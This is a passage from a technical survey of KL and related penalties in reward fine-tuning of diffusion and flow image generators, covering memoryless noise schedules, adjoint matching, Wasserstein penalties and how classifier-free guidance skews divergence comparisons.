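Many methods penalize the plain squared difference between the two networks' predictions, omitting the factor that would make it a KL divergence. Zhang, Wang and Zou note that the corresponding weight in preference training is often constant. For a flow model with the schedule of Liu and colleagues, a constant weight removes the 81-fold difference between the KL weights at t = 0.9 and t = 0.1. It therefore penalizes changes in the last steps, which set texture and fine detail, much less relative to changes in layout.

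Beyler and Bach (2026) prove in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that a path KL with time-dependent weights equals a combination of KL penalties on parts of the trajectory. For example, if the weight is 1 + w during the noisy part and 1 afterwards, the penalty is the full path KL plus w times the path KL of the noisy part alone. If every weight is at least 1, the weighted path KL is still an upper bound on the image-level KL.

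Beyler and Bach use the weights to hold the early steps, which determine the content of an image, close to the base model. They tested this by training a generator of handwritten MNIST digits to produce brighter images. With even weights, a model with an average brightness of 0.176 drew zeros 18.0 percent of the time and ones 3.4 percent, since a zero contains more ink than a one. With a weight of 100,000 on the steps from t = 1 to t = 0.55, a model reached a brightness of 0.180 and drew 10.5 percent zeros and 9.1 percent ones, closer to the nearly even split in the original digits. The dataset is tiny and the reward transparent, and Beyler and Bach leave large image models to future work. The test does show that the step weights can determine which features of the base model are lost for about the same reward.

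DRaFT simplifies further. Clark and colleagues describe their regularizer as a KL penalty, but they compute it as a coefficient times ‖ε_θ − ε_base‖² at the last denoising step only. Their sampler adds no noise after the start, so the true path KL would be infinite. Their ablation also suggests that the last step is a poor place to measure the change. They trained a LoRA by backpropagating through only the final steps, then applied it during different parts of a 50-step sampling run. The images changed substantially only when the LoRA was active for at least 10 to 20 steps, and using it early in sampling helped. The penalty restrains those early steps only indirectly, through the weights that all steps share.

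### Why published β values do not compare

The same β can constrain the model more tightly in one paper than in another. In the two-step example, the same shift of the output gives a penalty of 0.04β with a noise of 0.5 per step and 0.16β with a noise of 0.25. The penalty also changes if a paper leaves out the step weights, counts one step instead of 50, or averages the squared difference over coordinates instead of summing it. With 16,384 coordinates, a coefficient of 1 on the average is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.00006 on the sum.

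Reward scaling varies as much. DPOK puts a separate weight on the reward, so only the ratio of its two coefficients matters. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If that deviation is 0.02, a KL coefficient of 0.1 on the standardized scale is equivalent to 0.002 on the raw reward. As the images in a group come to score alike during training, the standard deviation falls, and the same coefficient constrains the model less.

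Beyler and Bach show that multiplying the step weights and the reward scale by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. They therefore plot their results against the reward each model achieved rather than the coefficient. A comparison between papers also needs to use achieved reward, along with a distance from the base model that both papers measured in the same way.

### Deterministic samplers and velocity penalties

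The last row of the table, where the steps add no noise, is the normal case for flow models. The starting noise fixes the whole trajectory, so changing the velocity anywhere along it produces a trajectory with zero probability under the base model, and the path KL is infinite. In the step formula, the term 1/σ grows without limit as σ approaches 0. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that with σ = 0, the best solution under a path KL penalty is to leave the base model unchanged.

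The image-level KL can still be finite for such a sampler, as the table shows, and in principle it could be computed by tracking how the velocity field spreads neighboring points apart along the whole trajectory. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, consider this too much computation for training. They train a flow model on its own images, give high-scoring ones more weight, and add a penalty on ‖v_θ − v_base‖² at noised versions of those images.

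They justify the penalty with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. Its square is the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖² over all ways of pairing samples x from the first with samples y from the second. Their theorem gives the bound

W₂² ≤ e^{2L} · ∫ E‖v_θ − v_base‖² dt

where L limits how quickly the base velocity can change between nearby points: the velocities at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them.

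The bound follows from pairing the images that the two models make from the same starting noise. The paired trajectories start together and separate because the two models' velocities differ at the same point and because, once the trajectories are apart, the base velocity differs between their positions. The separation therefore grows at a rate of at most ‖v_θ − v_base‖ plus L times the current separation. Over one unit of time, the L term can multiply the accumulated velocity differences by at most e^L, which becomes e^{2L} when squared. The Wasserstein distance uses the best pairing, so it can be no larger than the distance under this one.

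In the two-step example without noise, let each step last half a unit of time. A shift of 0.1 per step is then a velocity difference of 0.2, and the integral of its square is 0.04. L is 0 because the base velocity is zero everywhere, and W₂² is also 0.04 because every output moves by 0.2. If the second shift reverses the first, the integral is still 0.04 but W₂ is 0. The velocity penalty therefore counts shifts that cancel, as the path KL does, but it remains finite without noise. For a real network the factor e^{2L} can be very large (about 22,000 for L = 5), so the bound explains why the penalty helps limit the distance but gives no useful estimate of it.

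Fan, Shen and colleagues tested the penalty on three tasks. They trained an MNIST model to draw only even digits, and without the penalty it collapsed to nearly identical outputs. Raising the coefficient to 0.8 restored variety with little loss of reward. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, with a reward for images that compress well, larger coefficients steadily lowered both the reward and the estimated distance. With Stable Diffusion 3 and a reward for matching the prompt, every method without the penalty repeatedly produced almost the same picture, and adding the penalty restored varied compositions. The evidence for this last result is sample images, without a diversity score. They also show that the effect of the reward accumulates with every round of training, so the result depends on both the coefficient and when training stops.

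A Wasserstein penalty allows different damage than a KL penalty does. KL measures how much the probability of an image has changed, while the Wasserstein distance measures how far the image has moved. Beyler and Bach describe the exact solution under a penalty of β·W₂², which is to draw an image x from the base model and replace it with the image y that maximizes r(y) − β‖x − y‖². Each image moves a little to get a higher reward. The proportions of different subjects stay roughly the same, but nothing keeps y looking like an image that the base model would draw. On MNIST with the brightness reward, this solution adds the same constant to every pixel, so the black background turns gray instead of the digits getting brighter. The risk is greater with reward models that have exploitable errors, because adding a faint texture that wrongly raises the score moves the image very little.

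Later methods penalize the velocity difference without the Wasserstein argument. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) treats v_θ − v_base as the control of a deterministic system and trains it to match the gradient of a value function, where the value is the best achievable outcome from each point. *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the squared penalty with higher powers. Under a squared penalty, the best velocity change at each step is proportional to the reward gradient there. Under a fourth-power penalty, it is proportional to the cube root of the gradient, so a step with 8 times the gradient gets only twice the change, and the fine-tuning spreads more evenly over the steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their deterministic method does not produce the tilted distribution, which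 would require a stochastic sampler with the memoryless schedule. They avoid that schedule because it adds extremely large noise in the first steps, and they report much faster convergence without it.

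## Memoryless noise schedules and adjoint matching

A path KL penalty leads to the tilted distribution only if the final image is independent of the initial noise. Flow models usually don't meet this condition, because their sampler adds no noise along the way and the initial noise therefore determines the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed how this dependence biases fine-tuning. They also found the noise schedule that removes it and built a training algorithm, adjoint matching, on that schedule.

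### The initial value function bias

Fine-tuning changes the steps of the sampler, but the starting noise x_T still comes from the same Gaussian. The penalized objective therefore splits into a separate problem for every starting noise. The derivation of the tilted distribution applies to each problem on its own, and the best distribution over trajectories is

p*(path | x_T) = p_base(path | x_T)·exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

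where Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the images that the base model makes from x_T. With V(x_T) = −ln Z(x_T), the joint probability of a starting noise and its image becomes

p*(x_T, x_0) = p_base(x_T, x_0)·exp( r(x_0)/β + V(x_T) )

V is the value function of control theory, the lowest cost achievable from a given state. The extra factor exp(V(x_T)) is the initial value function bias. Because of it, fine-tuning cannot shift probability from starting noises that lead to bad images to those that lead to good ones. Language models do not have this problem because they start from the prompt rather than a random state.

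Suppose that half of all starting noises are of type A and half of type B, and that the base model generates either a beach, with reward 0, or a mountain, with reward 1. At β = 0.5, tilting multiplies the weight of mountains by e², about 7.4. If the base model generates mountains half the time, the tilted distribution has 88 percent mountains. Suppose also that the base model generates a mountain 10 percent of the time from A and 90 percent of the time from B. Under the path KL penalty, the probability of a mountain rises to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.9), or 45 percent, from A and to 99 percent from B. The average is 72 percent, below the 88 percent in the tilted distribution. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger links between noise and image.

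| Base: mountains from A | Base: mountains from B | Mountains after fine-tuning | Path KL | Image-level KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 99% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the noise-free sampler, where fine-tuning has no effect. In this example, a lower β would bring the share of mountains back to 88 percent. With more than two kinds of image, there is generally no single β that corrects the distribution, because the bias depends on both an image's reward and which noises lead to it.

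One remedy is to change the starting noise. In the second row, Z is 1.64 for A and 6.75 for B. If the sampler draws A and B in that proportion (20 percent to 80 percent), the share of mountains is 88 percent again. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that it is much more involved because it requires learning a value function, solving two control problems and training an extra model to produce the starting noise.

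### A schedule that forgets the starting noise

A sampler is memoryless if the starting noise and the final image are independent, meaning p_base(x_T, x_0) = p_base(x_T)·p_base(x_0). Z(x_T) is then the same for every starting noise, so the bias becomes a constant and the optimum is the tilted distribution, as in the first row of the table.

For rectified flow, the right schedule follows from treating the noising of an image as a random process in its own right. At time t the process must have shrunk the image by a factor of 1 − t and built up noise with variance t². To shrink the image at the right speed, it moves x toward zero at a rate of x/(1 − t). This also shrinks the noise already present, so the variance changes at a rate of σ² − 2t²/(1 − t). Since t² grows at a rate of 2t,

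σ² = 2t + 2t²/(1 − t) = 2t/(1 − t)

At t = 1 the process has multiplied the image by zero, so the final noise holds no information about it. The stochastic sampler with the same σ is this process run backwards, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the two produce the same distribution of whole trajectories. The sampler therefore starts from noise that has nothing to do with the image it ends on. The value of σ² is 0.22 at t = 0.1, 2 at t = 0.5 and 18 at t = 0.9, and it is infinite at t = 1. A sampling step simplifies to

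x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·(2v + x_t/(1 − t)) + σ·√Δ·ε

Proposition 1 of the paper identifies every memoryless schedule. For rectified flow these are the schedules σ² = 2t/(1 − t) + χ(t) for which

(1 − t')·exp( −∫_t^{t'} χ(s)/(2s²) ds ) → 0 as t' → 1

for every t below 1. Setting χ to zero satisfies this condition, and so does adding any amount of extra noise. A constant σ fails. Its χ falls toward minus infinity near t = 1, and the exponential then grows exactly as fast as 1 − t' shrinks.

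By Theorem 1, only the memoryless schedule, χ = 0, allows the sampler to be changed after training. Under this schedule, the optimal trajectories are still the noising process run backwards, but starting from images drawn from the tilted distribution. The network therefore learns the same velocity as it would from ordinary pre-training on those images, and this velocity works with any sampler, including the noise-free one. Under any other schedule, the trained velocity is right only for the sampler used in training. For older diffusion models, the memoryless schedule is the original stochastic DDPM sampler in the limit of small steps. Flow-GRPO uses the schedule σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), which is memoryless when a = √2.

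### The smallest penalty and a tight bound

The memoryless schedule also minimizes the path KL for a given change in velocity. At t = 0.5, the weight on the squared velocity difference is 1.0 for the memoryless schedule (σ ≈ 1.41) and 1.58 for σ = 0.7. With a = 0.7, the schedule of Liu and colleagues gives a penalty 58 percent above the minimum at every noise level.

With a memoryless noise schedule, the path KL equals the image-level KL at the optimum. The optimal model reweights each trajectory by exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z, which depends only on the final image, so trajectories that end in the same image keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The path KL exceeds the image-level KL by the expected KL between the two models' distributions over trajectories given the final image, and here that term is zero.

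To check this in one dimension, let the base model produce a standard normal distribution, with r(x) = x and β = 1. The tilted distribution is then normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and its KL from the base is 0.5. The tilted model's velocity differs from the base velocity by −t/m, where m = (1 − t)² + t². Squaring this difference, multiplying by the minimum weight (1 − t)/t, and integrating over t gives a path KL of exactly 0.5. With noise coefficient a = 0.7, the same velocity produces the same distribution of samples, but the path KL is 0.79.

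The path KL is at least as large as the image-level KL under any noise schedule. The two are equal at the optimum under the memoryless schedule, but before the model reaches the optimum, the path KL is only an upper bound on the image-level KL.

### How adjoint matching trains the model

Under the memoryless schedule, reward fine-tuning is a standard problem in stochastic optimal control, the study of how to steer random processes to minimize an objective. The best correction to the sampler at any state points along the negative gradient of the value function. Adjoint matching estimates that gradient from the reward model.

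1. Sample a batch of trajectories from the current fine-tuned model with the memoryless schedule, and store the states x_t.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at the final image and divide it by β, which gives g = ∇r(x_0)/β. Carry g back toward the noise, one step at a time, with g_{t+Δ} = g_t − Δ·Jᵀg_t. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of 2v_base + x/(1 − t) at the stored state.
3. Update the weights by least squares to reduce the sum over steps of ‖(2/σ)·(v_θ − v_base) + σ·g_t‖².

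The loss at a given step is zero when v_θ = v_base − (t/(1 − t))·g_t. The sign is negative because the sampler moves against the velocity. Trajectories that pass near the same state produce different gradients, and the regression averages them. One backward pass through the base network gives Jᵀg without building the matrix J.

In the one-dimensional example, the reward gradient at the image is 1 everywhere, and propagating it back to time t gives g_t = (1 − t)/m. The regression target is −(t/(1 − t))·g_t = −t/m, which is exactly the velocity change that produces the tilted distribution.

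β appears only in the second step, and the loss has no separate penalty term. The regression pulls the velocity back to the base wherever the reward gradient is zero, and halving β doubles the velocity change that a given trajectory asks for. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply the reward by λ, which equals 1/β.

The vector g_t is, up to its sign, the lean adjoint. The full adjoint is the gradient of the total future cost with respect to the current state. Changing the state changes the fine-tuned network's later corrections and the penalty on them, and the full adjoint includes a term for each effect. At the optimum these two terms cancel on average, because the best correction equals the average adjoint times −σ. The lean adjoint leaves both out. This changes the training gradient away from the optimum, but the paper proves that the optimal control is still the only one at which that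 gradient is zero.

Without these terms, the backward pass needs only the fixed base network. An iteration took about 156 seconds, compared with 204 with the full adjoint. Full adjoints are also much larger in magnitude. The team capped the loss at each step to keep extreme values out of the gradient, and the cap had to be 1,000 times higher for the full adjoint. They think the lean adjoint's smaller magnitude is a big reason it trains better.

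### Results on a text-to-image model

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues pre-trained their own flow model for 512 × 512 images and fine-tuned it on ImageReward. They ran each method three times, with 40,000 training prompts per run and 1,000 test prompts. They used HPSv2 as the held-out reward, and ClipScore and PickScore to measure how well images matched their prompts. They measured diversity by distances between DreamSim features, which approximate how people see visual similarity. The baselines included ReFL, DRaFT-1, which differentiates only the last sampling step, and DRaFT-40, which differentiates all 40. Training times were roughly similar. The table gives results for the noise-free sampler.

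| Method | ImageReward (trained on) | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full adjoint, β = 0.00008 | −0.25 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.001 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
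| Adjoint matching, β = 0.00008 | 0.78 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 raised ImageReward, the training reward, to 1.25, while adjoint matching raised it to 0.78. The additional reward brought no gain on HPSv2, where the two methods are within the margin of error, and it left the model noticeably less diverse, so DRaFT-1 overoptimized ImageReward. Adjoint matching also reduced diversity, losing about a quarter of the base model's even with the larger β. Diffusion-DPO, adapted to learn from the model's own samples, barely changed the base model.

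To test the memoryless schedule, the team also trained with a constant σ of 1 at β = 0.00008. With each model sampled under its own training schedule, the constant σ gave an ImageReward of 0.01, compared with 0.88 for the memoryless schedule. HPSv2 was also lower (20.8 vs. 25.0), while diversity was higher (41.3 vs. 34.5). The lower reward fits the theory, in which the initial value function bias reduces reward at the same β. But the comparison does not isolate the bias, because changing σ also changes the weight of every training step.

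### How close the runs came to the tilted distribution

None of these runs can have reached its theoretical optimum. At β = 0.00008, scoring 0.01 higher on ImageReward should multiply an image's odds by e^125, so the optimal model would produce nearly the same image every time for a given prompt. But the trained model still had two thirds of the base model's diversity.

The runs were, in effect, stopped early. After 250 iterations instead of 1,000, ImageReward was 0.22 and diversity 44.6. Under the memoryless sampler, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with slightly more momentum, raised ImageReward from 0.88 to 1.13 and lowered diversity from 34.5 to 26.7, while HPSv2 hardly changed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues present β as a more principled control than early stopping, which methods such as DRaFT-1 depend on. In their experiments, however, β, the learning rate and the number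 of iterations all seem to have determined a run's final reward and diversity.

The implementation also departs from the theory at both ends of the trajectory. With 40 steps, it replaced the infinite σ at t = 1 with about 9.1. It also raised σ at the last step from 0.23 to 0.32, which roughly doubles the target velocity change there. In theory, the fine-tuned model should hardly differ from the base model so close to the finished image, but the higher σ made training substantially faster. Each iteration trained on the last ten steps and on ten random steps from the first thirty. The cap on the loss eliminated the gradient from about three quarters of the terms at the ten noisiest steps.

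These choices concentrate training on the late steps. Sampling from a tilted distribution also requires changing the early steps, which determine the layout and subject of an image. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the training method than for the exact theory.

The large early noise also lowers the quality of the samples used in training. The stochastic and noise-free samplers draw from the same distribution only when the steps are small. With the base model and 200 steps, the memoryless sampler had a ClipScore of 28.4 and the noise-free one 28.5. The scores fell to 24.2 and 28.3 with 40 steps, the number used in training, and to 14.0 and 26.3 with 10 steps. At 10 steps, the memoryless sampler's images were almost all alike.

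### Scaling the noise down

Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, fine-tuned models of pressure fields, waves and fluid flow with a reward for obeying the governing equations. Their models work directly on pixels, and strong noise during sampling drove the fields away from anything realistic. They therefore scaled the variance down:

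σ² = (1 − κ)·2t/(1 − t), with κ between 0 and 1

Tauberschmidt and colleagues prove that this schedule is still memoryless for every κ below 1. This also follows from the condition in Proposition 1, because the expression there shrinks like (1 − t')^(1−κ). The schedule of Liu and colleagues is in the same family, with a² = 2(1 − κ), so it is also memoryless in continuous time for any positive a.

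With a finite number of steps, the guarantee weakens quickly as κ grows. For standard normal data with no noise added above t = 0.975 (one step of 1/40 below the start), the correlation between the starting noise and the result is 0.03 at κ = 0, 0.16 at κ = 0.5, 0.41 at κ = 0.755 (which corresponds to a = 0.7) and 0.69 at κ = 0.9.

A more serious problem is that Tauberschmidt and colleagues train with the scaled schedule but then generate without noise, which is valid under Theorem 1 only for κ = 0. In the one-dimensional example, the noise-free sampler shifts the mean by 2/(2 − κ) times the intended amount, which is a third too far at κ = 0.5. The scaled schedule therefore gives the tilted distribution only if it is also used for sampling. The error may matter little for their purpose, because they want lower physical residuals and tune the reward strength by hand.

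### Removing the noise altogether

Guo and colleagues remove the noise, which means they no longer target the exact tilted distribution. To test whether this helps, they fine-tuned SiT-XL/2, which generates images of ImageNet classes, with HPSv2 as the reward. They used the same quadratic penalty for the stochastic and deterministic versions.

| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | PickScore |
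|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.183 | −0.658 | 0.239 | 0.190 |
| Stochastic | all 50 | 0.279 | −0.084 | 0.244 | 0.197 |
| Deterministic | all 50 | 0.290 | 0.185 | 0.243 | 0.199 |
| Stochastic | last 10 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.206 |
| Deterministic | last 10 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.204 |

Over the full trajectory, the deterministic version was better on three of the four scores. When training covered only the last ten steps, where the memoryless σ is at most 0.71, both versions improved greatly and the stochastic one was slightly ahead on all four. The stochastic version's weaker results over the full trajectory therefore seem to come from the very noisy early steps and the long backward calculation through them, rather than from randomness itself. With a fourth- or sixth-power penalty, the deterministic version scored higher again, reaching an HPSv2 of about 0.33, but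 Guo and colleagues did not develop these penalties for the stochastic version.

Training only the last steps brings back a form of the initial value function bias. The state at the start of the trained part acts as the starting noise, and its distribution stays close to the base model's, apart from side effects of the shared weights. Fine-tuning can improve each image, but it cannot make one layout more common than another. This limits how much reward it can gain and may protect diversity. On FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, the deterministic method with a sixth-power penalty, trained on the last step alone, reached an HPSv2 of 0.470, and ReFL reached 0.466. Coverage, which measures how much of the base model's range the fine-tuned images still span, was 0.139 for the deterministic method and 0.047 for ReFL. Training on one step instead of all 20 also cut the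 time per iteration from 345 to 32 seconds.

### When the tilt holds at every noise level

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, place adjoint matching in a common framework with ReFL, DRaFT and GRPO. All of these methods train the network by regression toward the base model's prediction plus an estimate of the value gradient. They differ mainly in how they make the estimate and how heavily they weight each step. The framework starts from a formula for the optimal distribution of partly denoised images at every noise level:

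p*(x_t) = p_base(x_t)·Z(x_t)/Z

Z(x_t) is again the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the images that the base model makes from x_t, and Z is the same at all noise levels. At t = 1 the left side must be the Gaussian that every sampler starts from, so Z(x_T) has to be equal for all starting noises. A memoryless sampler meets this requirement because its output is independent of the starting noise. If the output depends on the starting noise, fine-tuning cannot exactly reach the target that the formula describes. Some methods add noise only at selected steps to reduce the variance of their estimates, but Lee and colleagues point out that this also changes the underlying control problem.

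Lee and colleagues disagree with the practice of training mainly on the late steps. Methods that estimate the reward gradient from a one-step guess at the final image are severely biased at noisy steps, so they give those steps little weight. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier evaluations did not reveal the harm this does because they relied on aesthetic rewards, which depend less on content. The older methods did much worse when trained on HPSv2.1 with prompts that specify objects, counts and positions. Replacing the one-step guess with the reward gradient at the finished image, and giving the noisy steps more weight, raised the reward substantially faster on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trade-off between reward and distance from the base model remained competitive. This substitute gradient skips the backward calculation of adjoint matching, so it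 loses the guarantee of the exact tilt but avoids the instability of carrying a gradient through the whole trajectory.

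## How classifier-free guidance distorts divergence measurements

Most text-to-image samplers run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. This technique, classifier-free guidance, replaces the network's prediction with

ε_w = ε_u + w·(ε_c − ε_u)

where ε_c is the prediction with the prompt, ε_u the prediction with the empty prompt, and w the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the plain conditional prediction. Typical scales are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The network can make both predictions because developers blank out the prompt for a fraction of its base training. Flow models apply the same formula to velocities.

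Users see images generated from the guided prediction, but a KL penalty may compare only the conditional predictions of the fine-tuned and base networks. Fine-tuning can change the guided and conditional predictions by very different amounts.

### How far the guided prediction moves

Let Δ_c and Δ_u be the changes that fine-tuning makes to the conditional and unconditional predictions. Since ε_w = w·ε_c + (1 − w)·ε_u, the guided prediction changes by

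w·Δ_c + (1 − w)·Δ_u

If one coordinate has ε_u = 0.20 and ε_c = 0.30, the guided prediction at w = 7.5 is 0.95. If fine-tuning then raises only ε_c by 0.01, the guided prediction rises by 0.075 to 1.025. If it raises both ε_u and ε_c by 0.01, the guided prediction rises by 0.01 to 0.96. The first increase is 7.5 times as large as the second, and its square is about 56 times as large.

Real changes fall between these cases. If Δ_c and Δ_u have the same length and cosine similarity ρ, guidance multiplies the squared difference by 1 + 2w(w − 1)(1 − ρ).

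| Change in the predictions | w = 1 | w = 4.5 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conditional one moves | 1 | 20 | 56 |
| Both move identically | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal lengths, ρ = 0.9 | 1 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Equal lengths, ρ = 0 | 1 | 32.5 | 98.5 |

The KL divergence of a sampling step is proportional to this squared difference. If the path KL computed from conditional predictions is 0.5, the path KL of the guided sampler at w = 7.5 could be 0.5 or 28. The guided sampler also visits different states, which changes the total further. If only the unconditional prediction changes, the conditional KL is zero even though the guided images change. The unconditional prediction can change to some degree in any run, because the same weights produce both predictions.

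A training program can avoid the problem by comparing the guided predictions of both models, which takes four network calls per state instead of two. Published guidance scales may also use a different convention. Clark and colleagues write guidance as (1 + w)·ε_c − w·ε_u, so their w is one less than the w used here. If their 7.5 follows this formula, it corresponds to 8.5 in the formula above, and the factor of 56 becomes 72.

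### Guidance raises scores without any training

Guidance resembles a reward tilt. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that it aims for as

p_base(x|c)·[p_base(x|c)/p_base(x)]^(w−1), renormalized

where c is the prompt and p_base(x) the distribution for an empty prompt. This is the tilted distribution for the reward ln[p_base(x|c)/p_base(x)] with β = 1/(w − 1), or about 0.15 at w = 7.5. The reward is high for images that the prompt makes much more likely.

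Suppose that the prompt "a beach" yields 60 percent wide views and 40 percent close-ups of shells, and that the ratio in the brackets is three times as high for the wide views. At w = 4.5, guidance multiplies the odds of a wide view by 3^3.5, or about 47, so wide views make up 98.6 percent of the images. Comparing a guided fine-tuned model with an unguided base model would wrongly attribute this loss of variety to fine-tuning. Real samplers reach this distribution only approximately. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026) also presents it as the intuition behind guidance, whose dynamics are more complicated in practice.

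*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifier-free guidance raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's scores from 0.24 to 0.63 on GenEval, from 0.204 to 0.279 on HPSv2.1 and from −0.58 to 0.85 on ImageReward. Their fine-tuned model, trained on five rewards and sampled without guidance, reached 1.49 on ImageReward, a gain of 2.07 over the unguided base model but only 0.64 over the guided one.

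Some scorers give higher scores as guidance increases, even after it starts to damage images. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion XL on the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" rose from 31.45 at w = 5.5 to 32.60 at w = 20, although the images deteriorated. On a larger set of prompts over the same range, every metric the paper tested except the aesthetic score and PickScore tended to be higher at larger scales. HPSv2 and ImageReward are therefore unreliable held-out rewards when fine-tuning has, in effect, increased a model's guidance.

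*Guidance Matters* offers a way to detect this. It splits a method's prediction ε* into a part along the guidance direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part gives an effective guidance scale:

w_e = (ε* − ε_u)·(ε_c − ε_u) / ‖ε_c − ε_u‖²

The paper applies this projection to eight sampling methods proposed as improvements on ordinary guidance. By HPSv2 score, Self-Attention Guidance beat ordinary guidance at w = 5.5 on 75 percent of 100 prompts. It won on 59 percent when ordinary guidance used w = 8.14, the effective scale of Self-Attention Guidance. Applying the same projection to a fine-tuned model, with the base model supplying ε_u and ε_c, would measure how much of the model's gain comes from extra guidance.

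A fair comparison also varies the guidance scale w for the base model and plots its reward and diversity at each setting. Fine-tuning has improved on guidance alone only if its results lie beyond that curve. Comparing against the base model only at w = 1 exaggerates the gain in reward, and comparing only at a very high w can hide a loss of diversity.

### Training with guidance switched on

Using one guidance scale throughout is the simplest way to keep the trained and deployed models the same. Clark and colleagues used 7.5 to train and test DRaFT, so the reward gradient acted on images like those users would see. Their KL penalty compares the "predicted ε" of the fine-tuned and pretrained models, which could mean the guided or the conditional prediction. If only the conditional prediction moves, the same coefficient's effect could differ by a factor of up to 56 between these two readings.

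A policy-gradient method must also include guidance in the probability of each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant of DDPO that reweights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the sampler used guidance, the step's Gaussian is centered on the guided prediction, and a ratio computed from the conditional prediction alone would be wrong. Clark and colleagues list "classifier-free guidance-aware training" among the techniques that improved DDPO. Differentiating the guided prediction gives w times the gradient of ε_c minus (w − 1) times the gradient of ε_u, so training changes both predictions. A KL divergence computed from the same Gaussians already includes guidance.

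Flow-GRPO also trains with guidance, and Zheng and colleagues criticize such methods for having to optimize two predictions at once. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) shows that results also depend on the algorithm. On the image model FLUX2-9B with a guidance scale of 4, Flow-GRPO ended at 54.6 percent on the GenEval2 benchmark, while a method that masks updates according to their divergence reached 87.4 percent.

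Adjoint matching appears to have been developed on an unguided model. The base model of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues scored −0.92 on ImageReward, closer to unguided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (−0.58) than to the guided version (0.85), though the models and prompts differ. Their theory also fits an unguided model better, because their result that the trained network works with any sampler requires a velocity that matches a real noising process, and a guided velocity generally does not.

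### DiffusionNFT: training without guidance

DiffusionNFT drops guidance and trains only the conditional prediction. It learns from finished images, so it doesn't need the probabilities of individual denoising steps.

1. A frozen copy of the model, v_old, generates a group of 24 images for each prompt, using any sampler.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, divides by a scale factor, clips the result to between −1 and 1, and maps it to a weight r between 0 and 1.
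3. It adds fresh noise to each image, giving a state x_t with known velocity v, and minimizes

r·‖(1 − b)·v_old + b·v_θ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖(1 + b)·v_old − b·v_θ − v‖²

Zheng and colleagues call the constant b "β", but it is not a KL coefficient. At b = 1 the first term pulls v_θ toward the velocity of a good image. The second pulls it toward 2v_old − v, the mirror image of a bad image's velocity on the other side of v_old. Minimizing the sum gives

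v_θ − v_old = (2/b)·Cov(r, v | x_t)

where the covariance runs over all the images that could have produced x_t. Suppose two such images are equally likely, one with r = 1 and velocity −1.2, the other with r = 0 and velocity 0.4. Then v_old is −0.4, the covariance is −0.4, and at b = 1 the new velocity is −1.2, that of the good image. Without the second term, the reward collapsed almost at once.

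Zheng and colleagues see guidance as a fixed version of the same idea, with the conditional prediction as the positive example and the unconditional one as the negative, and expect training to replace it. Without guidance, their model's GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO with guidance reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Liang and colleagues also obtained their highest final reward at w = 1, while at w = 10 the reward fell late in training. Both results are scores on the reward used in training, so they show that unguided models are easier to optimize, but not whether their image quality is better.

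DiffusionNFT does not penalize divergence from the base model. After each round, v_old moves part of the way toward the new weights. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) shows that, for a fixed v_old, the method's target is v_old's distribution multiplied by exp(2r/b). This is exact only for weak tilts, because DiffusionNFT averages r over the possible images, whereas the exact tilt averages exp(2r/b). When v_old moves, the tilts from successive rounds multiply. In the idealized case where v_old is fully replaced each round, 20 rounds at an effective β of 0.5 amount to a single round at 0.025. Moving v_old more slowly delays this, but keeping the divergence from v_old small in each round does not limit the total divergence from the base model.

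### Adding guidance after training

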